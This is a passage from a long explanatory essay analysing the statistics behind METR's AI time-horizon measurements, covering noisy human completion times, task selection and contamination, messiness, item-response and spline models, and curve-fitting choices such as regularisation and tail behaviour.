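The decline is almost the same without SWAA's one-step questions, so combining them with agent tasks doesn't explain it. This is the best evidence in METR's data that differences between the suites are not the main explanation. It doesn't rule out an effect from how tasks were selected within HCAST.

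The fall in $R^2$ means less than it seems to, because a narrower range of task lengths automatically lowers $R^2$, as a METR researcher replied. If every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the variation in success, however strongly it affected agents. METR built SWAA partly to widen the range, expecting $R^2$ to rise if the relation was real. That is a sound reason to add short tasks, but a rise in $R^2$ is weak evidence that length is the cause. Adding a group of short, easy one-step questions would raise $R^2$ just as much even if their format, not their length, made them easy.

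Task topics also vary with length. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range in which the best agents' horizons lay for most of 2025. Six of these took two to four hours, and most of those six were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR put at 59 minutes, succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the six longer ones. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in cybersecurity. If so, the drop would reflect the tasks' topic rather than their length.

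Chance is also a plausible explanation. With a 59-minute horizon and a slope of about 0.9, the model should solve roughly 27% of three-hour tasks. If it either solves a task or doesn't, and the six tasks are unrelated, it would fail all six about 15% of the time. The probability is higher because most of the tasks are of the same kind. Six tasks are too few to tell whether length, topic or bad luck caused the failures.

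Long tasks in METR's suites also tend to be messier. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes and surroundings that change on their own. The average score was 3.2, and very few short tasks scored high. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone predicted.

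Some of the effect of messiness therefore appears in the curve as an effect of length. The figure of 8 points may be too low, because the prediction from length already includes part of messiness's effect. It may also be too high, because METR chose features that it expected to trouble current agents.

Whether this counts as an artefact depends on what the curve is for. If long jobs in real life are also messier, a fair sample of them should be too. An agent's success would then really fall with length in that kind of work, even if messiness caused part of the fall. The curve misleads only if messiness rises with length at a different rate in the suite than in the work someone wants to predict. METR's suite may well understate the messiness of long tasks, since none of its tasks scored above 8 for messiness, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score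 between 9 and 15.

Comparing short and long tasks within many families of similar tasks would remove much of the confounding. The crossword tasks, for example, share a format and topic and differ mainly in size, so a decline from small grids to large ones could not come from switching between suites. However, larger puzzles may also be harder in ways that human solving time does not capture.

### How much results move when the tasks change

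Changing the tasks can move an agent's horizon by more than most corrections for noisy human times do.

| Change | Agent | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks removed from version 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min |
| Original suite replaced by version 1.1 | GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Original suite replaced by version 1.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min |
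| Original suite replaced by version 1.1 | GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| METR's tasks replaced by SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| METR's tasks replaced by SWE-bench Verified | o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

Memorised answers could explain the 40% drop for Claude Opus 4.6. METR has published the statements and solutions of 34 tasks in version 1.1: one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. A model that had trained on them could solve them whatever their length. If these tasks are mostly long, the model's success curve will be too flat and its estimated horizon too long.

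The evidence suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 gained because it is good at optimisation, not because it had seen the public tasks. Removing those tasks changes most other agents' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, and sometimes raises them. Claude Opus 4.6 gained mainly on RE-Bench, whose tasks involve optimisation, such as making a program faster. On four of the five tasks, it had success rates of 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%, compared with 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. It also does well on other optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench.

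The two horizons thus differ mainly in how much optimisation work their task suites include. RE-Bench supplies about a sixth of the tasks lasting eight hours or more in the full suite and none in the private one. Which horizon is right depends on how common such work is meant to be among long tasks.

Removing SWAA changes the horizons of agents from GPT-4 onwards by less than 10%, because these agents solve nearly all of its tasks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 solved none of the longer tasks, so their horizons depend entirely on SWAA.

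The change to version 1.1 moved weak agents' horizons down and strong agents' horizons up. METR attributes most of this shift to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and little to its new evaluation software. All 73 new tasks were existing HCAST tasks that had since passed METR's quality checks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite "without having a rigid selection criteria".

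SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source projects, differs more. Its developers checked that the issues were well specified and could be scored automatically. Claude 3 Opus's horizon was just over an eighth as long there as on METR's tasks, while o1's was 31% longer. Much of the gap for weaker agents probably comes from the human times, which are estimates for engineers who already know the project. METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four issues marked as taking under 15 minutes. The comparison therefore gives only an upper limit on the effect of the tasks themselves.

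METR's suite will keep changing as METR adds longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks are representative of real ones, but they warn that new, longer tasks may not follow the relation found so far between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is. If METR fixed the kinds of work and their proportions at each length before looking at any agent's results, a change in the curve would be easier to interpret.

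### Dropping tasks that every agent or no agent solves

Tasks that every agent solves, or that none solve, don't help show which agent is better. But removing them from a suite after many agents have attempted it distorts the relation between success and task length.

Suppose that all agents solve 60% of the short tasks, half of the agents solve another 30%, and no agent solves the last 10%. Average success is 75%. Of the long tasks, all agents solve 10%, half solve another 30%, and none solve the remaining 60%, so average success is 25%. If an analyst drops the tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails, only those that half of the agents solve are left. The success rate is then 50% at both lengths, so the decline disappears.

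The distortion arises because a short task stays in the suite only if some agent fails it, and a long task only if some agent solves it. The remaining short tasks are therefore unusually hard for their length, and the remaining long tasks unusually easy. Zhao treats this as the same kind of selection bias that Joseph Berkson described in hospital data in 1946. Hospital patients are not a random sample, so two diseases can appear related among them even if they are unrelated in the general population.

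Zhao measured the bias in simulations based on METR's sets of tasks. Zhao estimates whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a task from the gap, in doublings of human time, between the agent's curves for one success and for two successes in two runs. The true gap was 1 in some simulations and 0.5 in others. With all tasks included, the average error in the measured gap was between −0.021 and +0.010. Dropping tasks that all or no agents solve raised it to between +0.149 and +0.322.

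An error of that size matters for a gap of 0.5 or 1, and it biases the analysis towards the conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao did not test time horizons in this way, so the figures do not apply to them. METR keeps SWAA in its suite although current agents solve nearly all of it, which avoids the half of this filter that removes easy tasks. It should not replace those tasks with harder ones as more of the suite becomes easy for the best agents.

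### Two critiques and METR's replies

*How to game the METR plot* also argues that an AI company could raise its models' horizons without making them generally better at long tasks. METR has published short descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and most of those between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours long involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning, so a company could train on similar problems. A company might do this without intending to influence the measurement, because companies want models to have these skills anyway. Only 14 tasks are between one and four hours long, so one or two more successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon.

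METR largely accepts the concern. One of the 2025 paper's authors replied in the comments that the limited number and distribution of tasks were among the method's main limitations. METR added in January 2026 that companies can train their models on any task that a program can grade. METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

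The post's other objection is that a horizon may add little information to a plain success rate. Its author assumed a slope of 0.7 for every model and obtained roughly the same growth in horizons using only the task lengths and each model's overall success rate, without data on which tasks each model had solved. A METR researcher replied that other curves also give the same growth. The researcher thought the growth arose because task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a log scale, models' scores rise steadily, and longer tasks are consistently harder for models.

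The last of these conditions is essential, and it cannot be tested with a success rate. If an agent solved half of all tasks regardless of length, a fit with an assumed slope would put its horizon near the middle of the suite, and replacing every task with one twice as long would double that horizon. The horizon would reflect only METR's choice of tasks. METR's standard fit avoids this problem because it estimates the slope from the results, so it would give this agent a flat curve. The post is right that the growth of horizons is not independent evidence for the decline, but the results on individual tasks do provide such evidence.

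Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that no meaningful conclusions can be drawn from METR's benchmark, partly because its tasks are unrealistic. No model in the 2025 paper exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the low rate reflects both properties and can't show the effect of messiness alone.

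Witkin also argues that memorised solutions have distorted the results unevenly. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 35 HCAST families that Witkin could identify among the 46 in the original suite, 11 contain tasks with public solutions and another 10 contain tasks that are public without solutions. METR's count of 28 public HCAST tasks therefore understates the problem. If some tasks that METR treats as private have solutions elsewhere on the internet, removing the public ones would not remove all the memorised answers. Even so, a public solution shows only that a model may have seen it. To explain the decline, memorisation would also have to be more common among short tasks than long ones, and Witkin gives no evidence of that.

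The rest of the critique concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited many of them through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on a task received the bonus for speed, so Witkin expects that most people earned more by working slowly. METR worries instead that its payments encouraged people to give up early. Both could be true if people took their time on tasks they expected to finish and quickly abandoned the others.

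A uniform slowdown would not affect the slope, but Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform, because experts might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. This is plausible, and it would make the growth rate of horizons less certain. But it would also mean that true human times span a narrower range than the recorded ones, so agents' success would fall more steeply with true human time than METR's curve shows.

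METR did not comment before the critique appeared. In its January 2026 note, a general answer to critics, METR accepts that horizons are imprecise and that the tasks are cleaner than real work. It still maintains that horizons have grown over the long run, and it defends using human time to express AI performance. Witkin's points support METR's own advice to read human times as those of a new hire. They do not explain why agents solve fewer of the longer tasks within HCAST, so they do not justify the conclusion that the data are worthless.

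## How closely human time tracks difficulty for AI

Even if METR knew exactly how long every task takes a skilled person, its curve would predict agents' success imperfectly, because what slows people down only partly overlaps with what makes agents fail. Kwa and colleagues found an example of this when they tried to make one HCAST task messier. The task is to find a fact in "the AR report", which is somewhere in a set of nested folders, and it took people 24 minutes. When the researchers gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the instructions, people needed 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. With the original instructions, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the report was actually called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

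Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things that current language models generally know, such as how to set up port forwarding. But two of the tasks that agents find hardest, compared with others of similar length, involve working out a hidden function when every query counts against them. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry calls human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models" and names it and the choice of tasks as the biggest sources of uncertainty in time horizons.

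### Inferring difficulty from results

An item-response model infers a task's difficulty from which agents solve it, whatever the task's length. In the version most common in educational testing, agent $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\eta_i - d_j)\big)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the agent's ability and $d_j$ is the task's latent difficulty. The discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the task separates agents just above that difficulty from agents just below it. The fit estimates all of these together from the table of successes and failures. Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the predictions, so the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

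Human time can then enter as a predictor of difficulty:

$$d_j = c + g\log t_j + u_j$$

Here $g$ is the effect of length and $u_j$ is a residual covering everything else. Dividing the residual by $g$ converts it to log length, $\delta_j = u_j/g$. A task with $\delta_j = \log 4$ is as hard for agents as a typical task that takes people four times as long. METR's standard curve has no such residual. Kwa and colleagues preferred to fix difficulty in advance, partly because in an item-response model one agent's score can depend on how the other agents did.

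Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each agent's success on each task exceeded or fell short of what the task's length predicted. The average correlation between agents was 0.38 for these residuals, compared with about 0.7 for raw success rates. To some extent, then, agents tend to do worse than predicted on the same tasks.

However, errors in the human times would produce the same pattern, because every agent does worse than expected on a task whose recorded time is too short. Timing more people on each task can separate these errors from real difficulty, but running the agents more times can't. If a task has only one recorded time, an analyst can at best estimate the typical noise from other tasks and subtract its variance from the total.

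### Typical tasks and average success

Moss built a model of this kind in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, mainly to forecast horizons, and pointed out that an 80% horizon can mean two things. It can be the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of typical difficulty for that length, or the length at which the agent's success rate averages 80% over all tasks of that length, including the unusually easy and hard ones.

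Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour on typical tasks, with a slope of 1. At every length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long. On 15-minute tasks, the agent succeeds on 80% of typical ones, 98% of easy ones and 29% of hard ones, for an average of 69%. The average reaches 80% only when tasks take six minutes. On one-hour tasks, the three rates are 50%, 91% and 9%, for an average of 50%. Averaging over all tasks therefore leaves the 50% horizon at one hour but shortens the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to six.

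In Moss's model, the 80% horizon for typical tasks is roughly ten times as long as the average horizon. The gap is larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon is 21 minutes on typical tasks and 48 seconds on average. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss argued that anyone predicting success on a random task needs the average horizon, and that METR's figure was about ten times too long because it was roughly the horizon for typical tasks.

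Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, replied in the comments that METR's figure is closer to the average, since the data around one hour include every run on every task of about that length. Moss accepted that the figure was not the typical one, but doubted that it could be the average, which in Moss's model requires integrating over the residuals. Barry answered that a model without residuals absorbs the variation into the shape of its curve. Barry and Kwa are right, because the share of successes on one-hour tasks estimates average success on those tasks, just as one can estimate people's average height without knowing why heights vary.

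If METR's curve estimates the average, its 80% horizon should be close to Moss's average figure, but it is about eight times as long. Kwa compared the figures for an agent that appeared to be Claude Opus 4.5. The slopes in the table assume a 50% horizon of five hours, close to METR's estimates for that agent.

| | 80% horizon | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|
| Moss, typical task | 110 min | 1.4 |
| METR | 42 min | 0.7 |
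| Moss, average over tasks | 5 min | 0.3 |

Kwa instead expected a better estimate of the average to lie above METR's 42 minutes and below the typical figure, because noise in the human times flattens METR's curve.

The slopes suggest that Moss's model spreads difficulty too widely. If $\delta$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, averaging over tasks flattens the curve by about the same factor as Berkson error:

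$$\beta_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,\beta^2 s^2}}$$

The average curve's slope cannot exceed about $1.7/s$, however steep the curve is for a single task. An average slope of 0.7 therefore limits $s$ to about 2.4, a factor of 11 in human time. Moss mentions that a sizeable share of tasks are as hard for agents as tasks 22 times as long. If that factor of 22 is about one standard deviation, $s$ is 3.1 and the average slope cannot exceed 0.55.

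Success rates on tasks of similar length support METR's figure. METR also fitted straight lines locally, without assuming how difficulty is distributed. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes before any correction for noise, close to the standard curve's 70. Moss's average figure for the best agents then in the data was about six minutes. Typical and average tasks do differ, but a tenfold gap is probably too large.

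Barry's explanation, that Moss's spread includes the errors in researchers' estimates, probably accounts for little of this. METR puts the error in estimates at 1.05, and removing that from a spread of 3.1 leaves 2.9. Using the same spread for every task length may matter more. Moss noticed a cluster of very short tasks that were much easier than the straight line predicts, and these would widen the spread that the model also applies to hour-long tasks. Moss also let discrimination vary between tasks, which can lower the average further.

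### A shared curve from human time to difficulty

Moss's model assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with log human time. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. Their simpler model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_i - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha_i$ depends on the agent and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. The function $f$ is a monotone spline, a smooth curve of joined pieces that can bend but never fall. All 26 agents share the same $f$ and the same slope $\beta$. METR had previously tried splines too, but they predicted no better than a straight line with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline for each agent. Sharing the curve lets every agent's results help locate its bends.

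Their fuller model is an item-response model in which each task's difficulty is the value of $f$ at its human time, plus a family effect and a task-specific residual. The spreads of the family effect and the residual can change with task length. The family effect accounts for related tasks being harder or easier together, which METR accounts for by giving tasks in large families less weight.

This model also allows for correlation between an agent's runs on the same task. A straight-line curve with independent runs predicts that all runs in a set will succeed or all will fail about 60% of the time, against 83% in METR's data. The prediction is too low because the curve gives an agent the same chance on every task of a given length. Differences in difficulty explain some of this gap. But one agent may also be unusually good or bad at a particular task, which a single difficulty score shared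 by all agents can't account for. Nguyen and Fithian therefore gave each agent its own chance on each task, which varies around the value predicted from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty.

Correlated runs provide less information than independent ones. If the correlation between runs were 0.8, for example, six runs would provide only as much information as $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.8) = 1.2$ independent runs. A statistical model that treats all six as independent gives too much weight to the tasks an agent attempted most often.

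Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises almost in a straight line with log human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. To test the models, they divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in four ways, two for the whole curve and two for the 50% and 80% horizons, and weighted the tasks in three ways for each, which gave 12 measures. Both new models did better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12, and that straight line did better than METR's standard curve on 11.

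Much of the improvement comes from six agents, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual agents, the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest agents, the curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch hardly changes current horizons.

Some of the flatness may come from the time people spend reading instructions. The method also can't distinguish a flat stretch from a slight dip, because the spline isn't allowed to fall. Since Nguyen and Fithian treat the human times as well measured, random errors in those times could have made the bend look more gradual than it is.

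### What the flat stretch does to horizon jumps

An agent's horizon is the human time at which $f$ reaches the agent's level of ability. The same small gain in ability therefore lengthens the horizon much more where $f$ is flat than where it is steep. This is why going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. An agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task.

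For the same reason, horizons in this range are hard to estimate precisely. A few extra successes can move an agent's estimated horizon from one end of the flat stretch to the other. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for the six agents fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which always assume a logistic curve.

METR's chart is a better guide to agents' ability than to their time horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two agreed almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996). Their own horizons, which account for the bend in the curve, differed more from METR's. The ability scores probably agree so well because METR fits each agent's curve to tasks of all lengths, and a straight line is close enough over that whole range to rank and space the agents well.

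Equal steps on METR's chart represent roughly equal gains in ability on this suite, but the times on its axis are unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons correct the times, but equal steps then no longer represent equal gains in ability. Neither chart shows how much more useful one agent is than another, because a unit of ability is only a change in the log odds of success on METR's tasks.

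Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between human time and difficulty could bend again for tasks longer than those in the current suite, and that a straight-line model would not show the bend. If difficulty levelled off between, say, two days and two weeks, time horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, horizons would stall even as agents kept improving.

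### Messier tasks of equal length

AI agents tend to do worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length predicts. METR's 16 features of messy work include an opponent that exploits mistakes and the lack of a ready-made way to check an answer before submitting it. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks for messiness, and the scores accounted for 25% of the variation in success that remained after allowing for length. Success was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional feature.

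Most of the messiness effect is probably a real difference in difficulty, though errors in the human times could account for some of it. Messier tasks tend to be longer, so among tasks with the same recorded time, the messy ones probably have longer true times. In the earlier example of two kinds of task with noisy times, one kind typically took 16 times as long as the other, but among tasks recorded as one hour, the typical true times were 47 and 77 minutes. At METR's rate of 7.7 points per doubling, that difference would lower success by five to six points. A single messy feature goes with a larger drop, even though it is unlikely to make tasks 16 times as long.

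The score remains a crude summary. It weights every feature equally, and the experiment with scrambled file names shows that a change can make a task messier for people but easier for an agent. Three quarters of the remaining variation is unrelated to the score, and some of that must be noise in the human times.

### Where length predicts poorly

On some other kinds of task, length hardly predicts success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to existing benchmarks, using already available measures of length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to realistic tasks from their own occupations.

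| Tasks | Measure of length | How success changes |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST (for comparison) | Human time | Falls 7.7 points per doubling, averaged over agents |
| Video-MME, questions about videos | Length of the video | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 81.7% under 2 minutes, 67.4% at 30 to 60 minutes |
| CG-Bench, questions about videos | Length of the relevant clips | GPT-4o mini: falls 0.9 points per doubling (95% interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3) |
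| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming jobs | Price of the job | o1: no significant correlation |
| Workplace tasks judged by workers | Time reported by a worker | Falls about 2 points per doubling, over 41 models |

METR considers a time horizon meaningless if, for most models, the odds of failure rise by less than a factor of 1.28 with each doubling of length. Video-MME failed this test. Extending its trend would give Gemini 1.5 Pro a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of what the model can do.

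The video results use the length of the video rather than the time a person needs to answer a question about it, so they don't show that human time is a poor predictor. Someone with a video player can skip to the right part, and METR thinks the number of steps in answering doesn't grow much with the video's length. To see whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relation between length and success, METR tested GPT-4o mini on CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a question depends on. Even this measure hardly predicted success. But it also measures footage, not human time, and METR found no readily available human times for such questions.

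The SWE-Lancer result is more puzzling because the benchmark's jobs resemble METR's own tasks and price should be a reasonable guide to hours of work. METR still had no explanation in January 2026. A job's price may also depend on urgency or the client's budget, so the result could come from a poor measure of time. Timing several programmers on a sample of cheap and expensive jobs would test this.

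On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, success depends strongly on how long a problem takes humans. METR suspects that this is because the longer problems are also harder in other ways. The slope on any benchmark thus reflects both the effect of length itself and how much other kinds of difficulty increase with length.

### The workplace tasks

The survey by Mertens and colleagues is the most serious challenge to the idea that AI success generally falls steeply with human time. The researchers took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept those that a language model could speed up by at least 10%. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long, and 41 models answered them in up to 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from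 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The data cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

Models met this standard 60% of the time, and a tenfold increase in the reported time lowered the log odds of success by only 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data, they found a drop of 1.08. Removing the shortest tasks changed this only to 0.99, so METR's one-step questions don't explain the difference. Subject matter doesn't explain it either, since the drop for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29. Across occupational groups, the drop ranged from 0.39 in personal care to about zero in several others.

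The real gap may be more than fourfold. The 1.08 figure appears to come from pooling METR's agents, which flattens the curve because the agents' success falls at different task lengths. Individual agents in the 2025 paper have slopes of 0.8 to 1, or about 1.8 to 2.3 in these units. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their own models separately, few of the curves were much steeper than the pooled one.

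Each human time in the survey is a single worker's estimate, and such estimates are noisy. Mertens and colleagues simulated how much error it would take to flatten a slope from 1.08 to 0.27. They generated results as if the reported times were exact, then added random error to the times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

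This calculation overstates the error required, because the reported times already contain any error the workers made. Adding more error spreads the simulated times much more widely than the workers' answers, 80% of which lie between half an hour and 25 hours. If the total spread stays at its observed value, the formula for classical error gives the same flattening at a reliability ratio of about 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the variance in reported log times is real. The median error is then a factor of about 2.4. METR's estimates are not much better, since their log standard deviation of 1.05 corresponds to a median error of a factor of 2.0.

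If the reported times had errors as large as METR's, the true slope in the survey would be about 0.5. Noise in those times could explain the whole gap between the survey's slope and 1.08 only if most tasks really took between about one and seven hours. That is possible, because every example had to fit into a short text with a short answer, and some workers may have reported how long such work takes on the job instead. Noise could explain the gap between the survey and individual METR agents only if the reported times were almost entirely noise, which is harder to believe.

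Noise in the ratings could also flatten the curve. If workers misjudged one answer in five at random, the measured difference in acceptance between short and long tasks would be 60% of the true difference. METR's automatic scoring avoids this kind of noise.

HCAST agents also work through many steps with tools, whereas the models in the survey wrote a single reply to a prompt containing all the necessary information. A task that takes a person a day because of gathering documents and consulting colleagues may be no harder than a one-hour task once someone has put everything into a 150-word prompt. The true effect of length could therefore be small in the survey and large in METR's suite.

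The survey can't show how much each explanation contributes, because it has only one reported time for each example. Asking several workers to estimate times for the same examples would show how much they disagree, and timing people as they write the answers would show whether the estimates measure the work the models did.

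## Errors introduced by the fitted curve

METR's success curve has only two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon and the slope, so an agent's results on tasks of one length affect the curve's predictions at every other length. This can make the estimated horizons wrong even when the human completion times are exact and the sample of tasks is fair.

Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, and succeeds on 90%, 50% and 10% of them. A logistic curve fits these rates exactly, with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The next version of the agent has the same success rates on the two shorter lengths but succeeds on 50% of the four-hour tasks. No logistic curve can pass through 90%, 50% and 50%. The best fit gives 82%, 65% and 42%, so the 50% horizon rises to 2 hours 32 minutes while the 80% horizon falls to 19 minutes. The lower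 80% horizon makes the new version look less reliable on short tasks, although its results there have not changed.

METR acknowledged in January 2026 that when an agent improves on its hardest tasks, its 80% horizon can fall in this way. This may have happened to Claude Opus 4.5. On the original suite, its 50% horizon of 289 minutes was the longest METR had published, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

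Failures on long tasks can also lower the fitted curve at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on tasks of two to four hours pushed its curve below the 95% confidence interval for its actual success rate on tasks of 30 minutes to an hour. As a result, its 50% horizon was under an hour even though it solved most of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

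### Failures on easy tasks

A logistic curve has thin tails, meaning its predictions approach 100% quickly as tasks get shorter. With a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, it predicts success on 98.4% of one-minute tasks and 99.9% of 3.5-second tasks. Real agents, however, occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them.

A few failures on tasks where the curve predicts near-certain success can flatten the whole curve, because METR chooses the horizon and slope that make the observed results most probable. A failure on a task where the curve predicts a 50% success rate halves the probability of the results. A failure where it predicts 99.9% divides that probability by 1,000, about as much as ten failures at 50%. If a flatter curve predicts 98% for the same task, the failure divides the probability by only 50. The best fit is therefore often too flat for most tasks, because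 a flatter curve gives the unexpected failures a higher probability.

Alexander Barry demonstrated the effect for METR by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This can only improve the agent's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the curve's slope steepened from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The original and altered curves cross at roughly five hours, where both predict a success rate of about 62%. The original curve is flatter, so it is lower for shorter tasks, which shortens the 80% horizon, and higher for longer tasks, which lengthens the 50% horizon.

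Dropping the SWAA tasks, which are METR's one-step questions, barely changes the time horizons of recent models, so most of the distortion for Claude Opus 4.6 probably comes from failures on tasks of 1 to 15 minutes.

Nine hours is not a corrected horizon, because the agent did fail those tasks. The test shows how strongly results on short tasks influence an estimate meant to describe tasks of about half a day. No other agent's 50% horizon fell substantially in the same test, probably because the suite contains enough tasks beyond their horizons to constrain the right side of the curve.

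### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's own code added to this flattening. Instead of choosing the most probable curve, it maximised

$$C\sum_j w_j\big[S_j\log p_j + (1-S_j)\log(1-p_j)\big] - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

where $S_j$ is the agent's observed success rate on task $j$, $p_j$ is the rate the curve predicts, and $w_j$ is the task's weight. The sum measures how probable the curve makes the results. The last term is a penalty that grows with the slope, so the code settled on a slope slightly below the most probable one.

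Regularisation penalties like this are common in machine learning, where they stop models with many parameters from fitting noise. But this one pulled every slope towards zero, the value a slope would have if task length did not affect success, and METR had no reason to favour that value.

The penalty applied only to the slope, so the fit still had to match the agent's overall success rate. Flattening a curve under that condition makes it pivot around the middle of the suite. The 50% horizons of strong agents rose and those of weak agents fell, while agents in between changed less. The 80% horizons fell for nearly all agents. Classical error in the human times produces much the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to tell which of the two caused it.

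Removing the penalty lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's published 50% horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. Earlier agents' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more. METR's code still contains the penalty, with $C$ set to 100,000, which weights the results so heavily that the penalty has no practical effect.

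### Other curves

Curves that agree closely in the middle can differ widely at the ends. The three curves in the table all pass through 80% success at 15 minutes and 50% at one hour.

| Curve | 3.5 seconds | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 99.9% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Cauchy | 95% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Weibull | 99.8% | 80% | 50% | 12% | 0.1% |

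The Cauchy curve replaces $\sigma(x)$ with $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(x)$, which has very thick tails, so even a trivial task carries a noticeable risk of failure and an unexpected failure barely changes the curve's slope. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats task failure as the equivalent of death. Its tail is nearly as thin as the logistic curve's on short tasks, but the curve falls much faster than the logistic on long ones.

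Barry tried both, along with nine other methods. One keeps the logistic curve but multiplies its predictions by 0.995, so the predicted chance of success never exceeds 99.5%. Barry based this reliability ceiling loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. With the ceiling, a single failure can divide the probability of the results by at most 200.

Another method allows for correlation between an agent's runs on the same task. Barry set the correlation to 0.1, which is probably far too low. On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded in every run or failed in every run, which implies a correlation of about two thirds. A higher value would give much less weight to repeated failures on one easy task.

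Two other methods fit the logistic and Cauchy curves by minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. The squared difference is at most 1, so a wrong prediction near 100% cannot dominate the fit.

The remaining methods, which include local linear regression and a monotone spline, assume less about the curve's shape. A rolling average takes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length, and isotonic regression finds the best fit among all curves that never rise.

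METR had said in January that a monotone spline would be better than its logistic curve, but gave several reasons for not using one. It had treated 80% horizons as something of an afterthought, wanted a method that was easy to understand, and needed about 300,000 fits to reproduce its analysis, mostly for the confidence intervals. It also thought there were too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Barry's spline had 15 knots, the points where its pieces join, for every agent. Nguyen and Fithian later successfully fitted a spline with four knots between its ends, shared by all agents.

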